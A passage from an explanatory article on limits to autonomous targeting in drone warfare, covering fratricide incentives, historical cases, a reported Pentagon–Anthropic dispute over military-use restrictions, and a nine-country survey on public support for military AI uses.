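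Even an army that ignores civilian deaths has a reason to limit autonomous targeting, because drones could hit its own troops. Both sides in Ukraine use T-72 tanks, so a drone that targets any tank it recognises could attack friendly ones near the front. Commanders have less reason to hold back far behind enemy lines, where there are few friendly vehicles. The pressure to let drones choose targets should therefore be strongest for long-range attacks, which also tend to reach places where more civilians live.

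Other cases support parts of this. After Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have a greater role, although Iraq was firing few missiles and caution carried little risk. Fibre-optic drones show that armies may compete over resistance to jamming without giving up control, since Ukraine raced to copy a Russian weapon that a pilot steers until impact. Landmines provide contrary evidence. Reuters notes that Russian threats have recently led European states to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which was a binding limit on a crude autonomous weapon. However, a mine stays where soldiers put it, so its users know more about where it will act than the crew of a roaming drone does.

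Companies have tried to set limits too. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, mention a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over restrictions the company wanted on military uses of its AI. The same competition can weaken a supplier's restriction if the army can buy a similar product from someone else.

### What the public accepts

Voters could make restraint easier or harder for governments. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

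| | Supports a decision | Person in the loop | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds supply routes in satellite images | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In all nine countries, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The gap was widest in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine took over more of the decision, and the system that kills without human intervention had the least support in every country.

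Average support for the lowest-ranked system fell below 4, the middle of a scale from 1 to 7, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defence system acting on a battlefield, so the ratings may not apply to offensive weapons. Each of the six uses also involves a different task, so the survey cannot show that lethality and automation alone explain the differences in support. People may favor some uses because they like the task itself, such as providing evacuation routes.

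The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. In an unplanned analysis, it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system. Jungherr and colleagues expect this link would have been stronger if the question had described an offensive weapon. The strongest predictor of support overall was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force.

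People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One of their explanations resembles the reasoning of the two jamming armies: people who consider AI dangerous, and assume that other countries are building it into weapons, may want their own country to have it too. Another is that some people regard AI as important, and so rate both its risks and its uses highly. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had the most recent reason to weigh the danger of such weapons against that of going without them.
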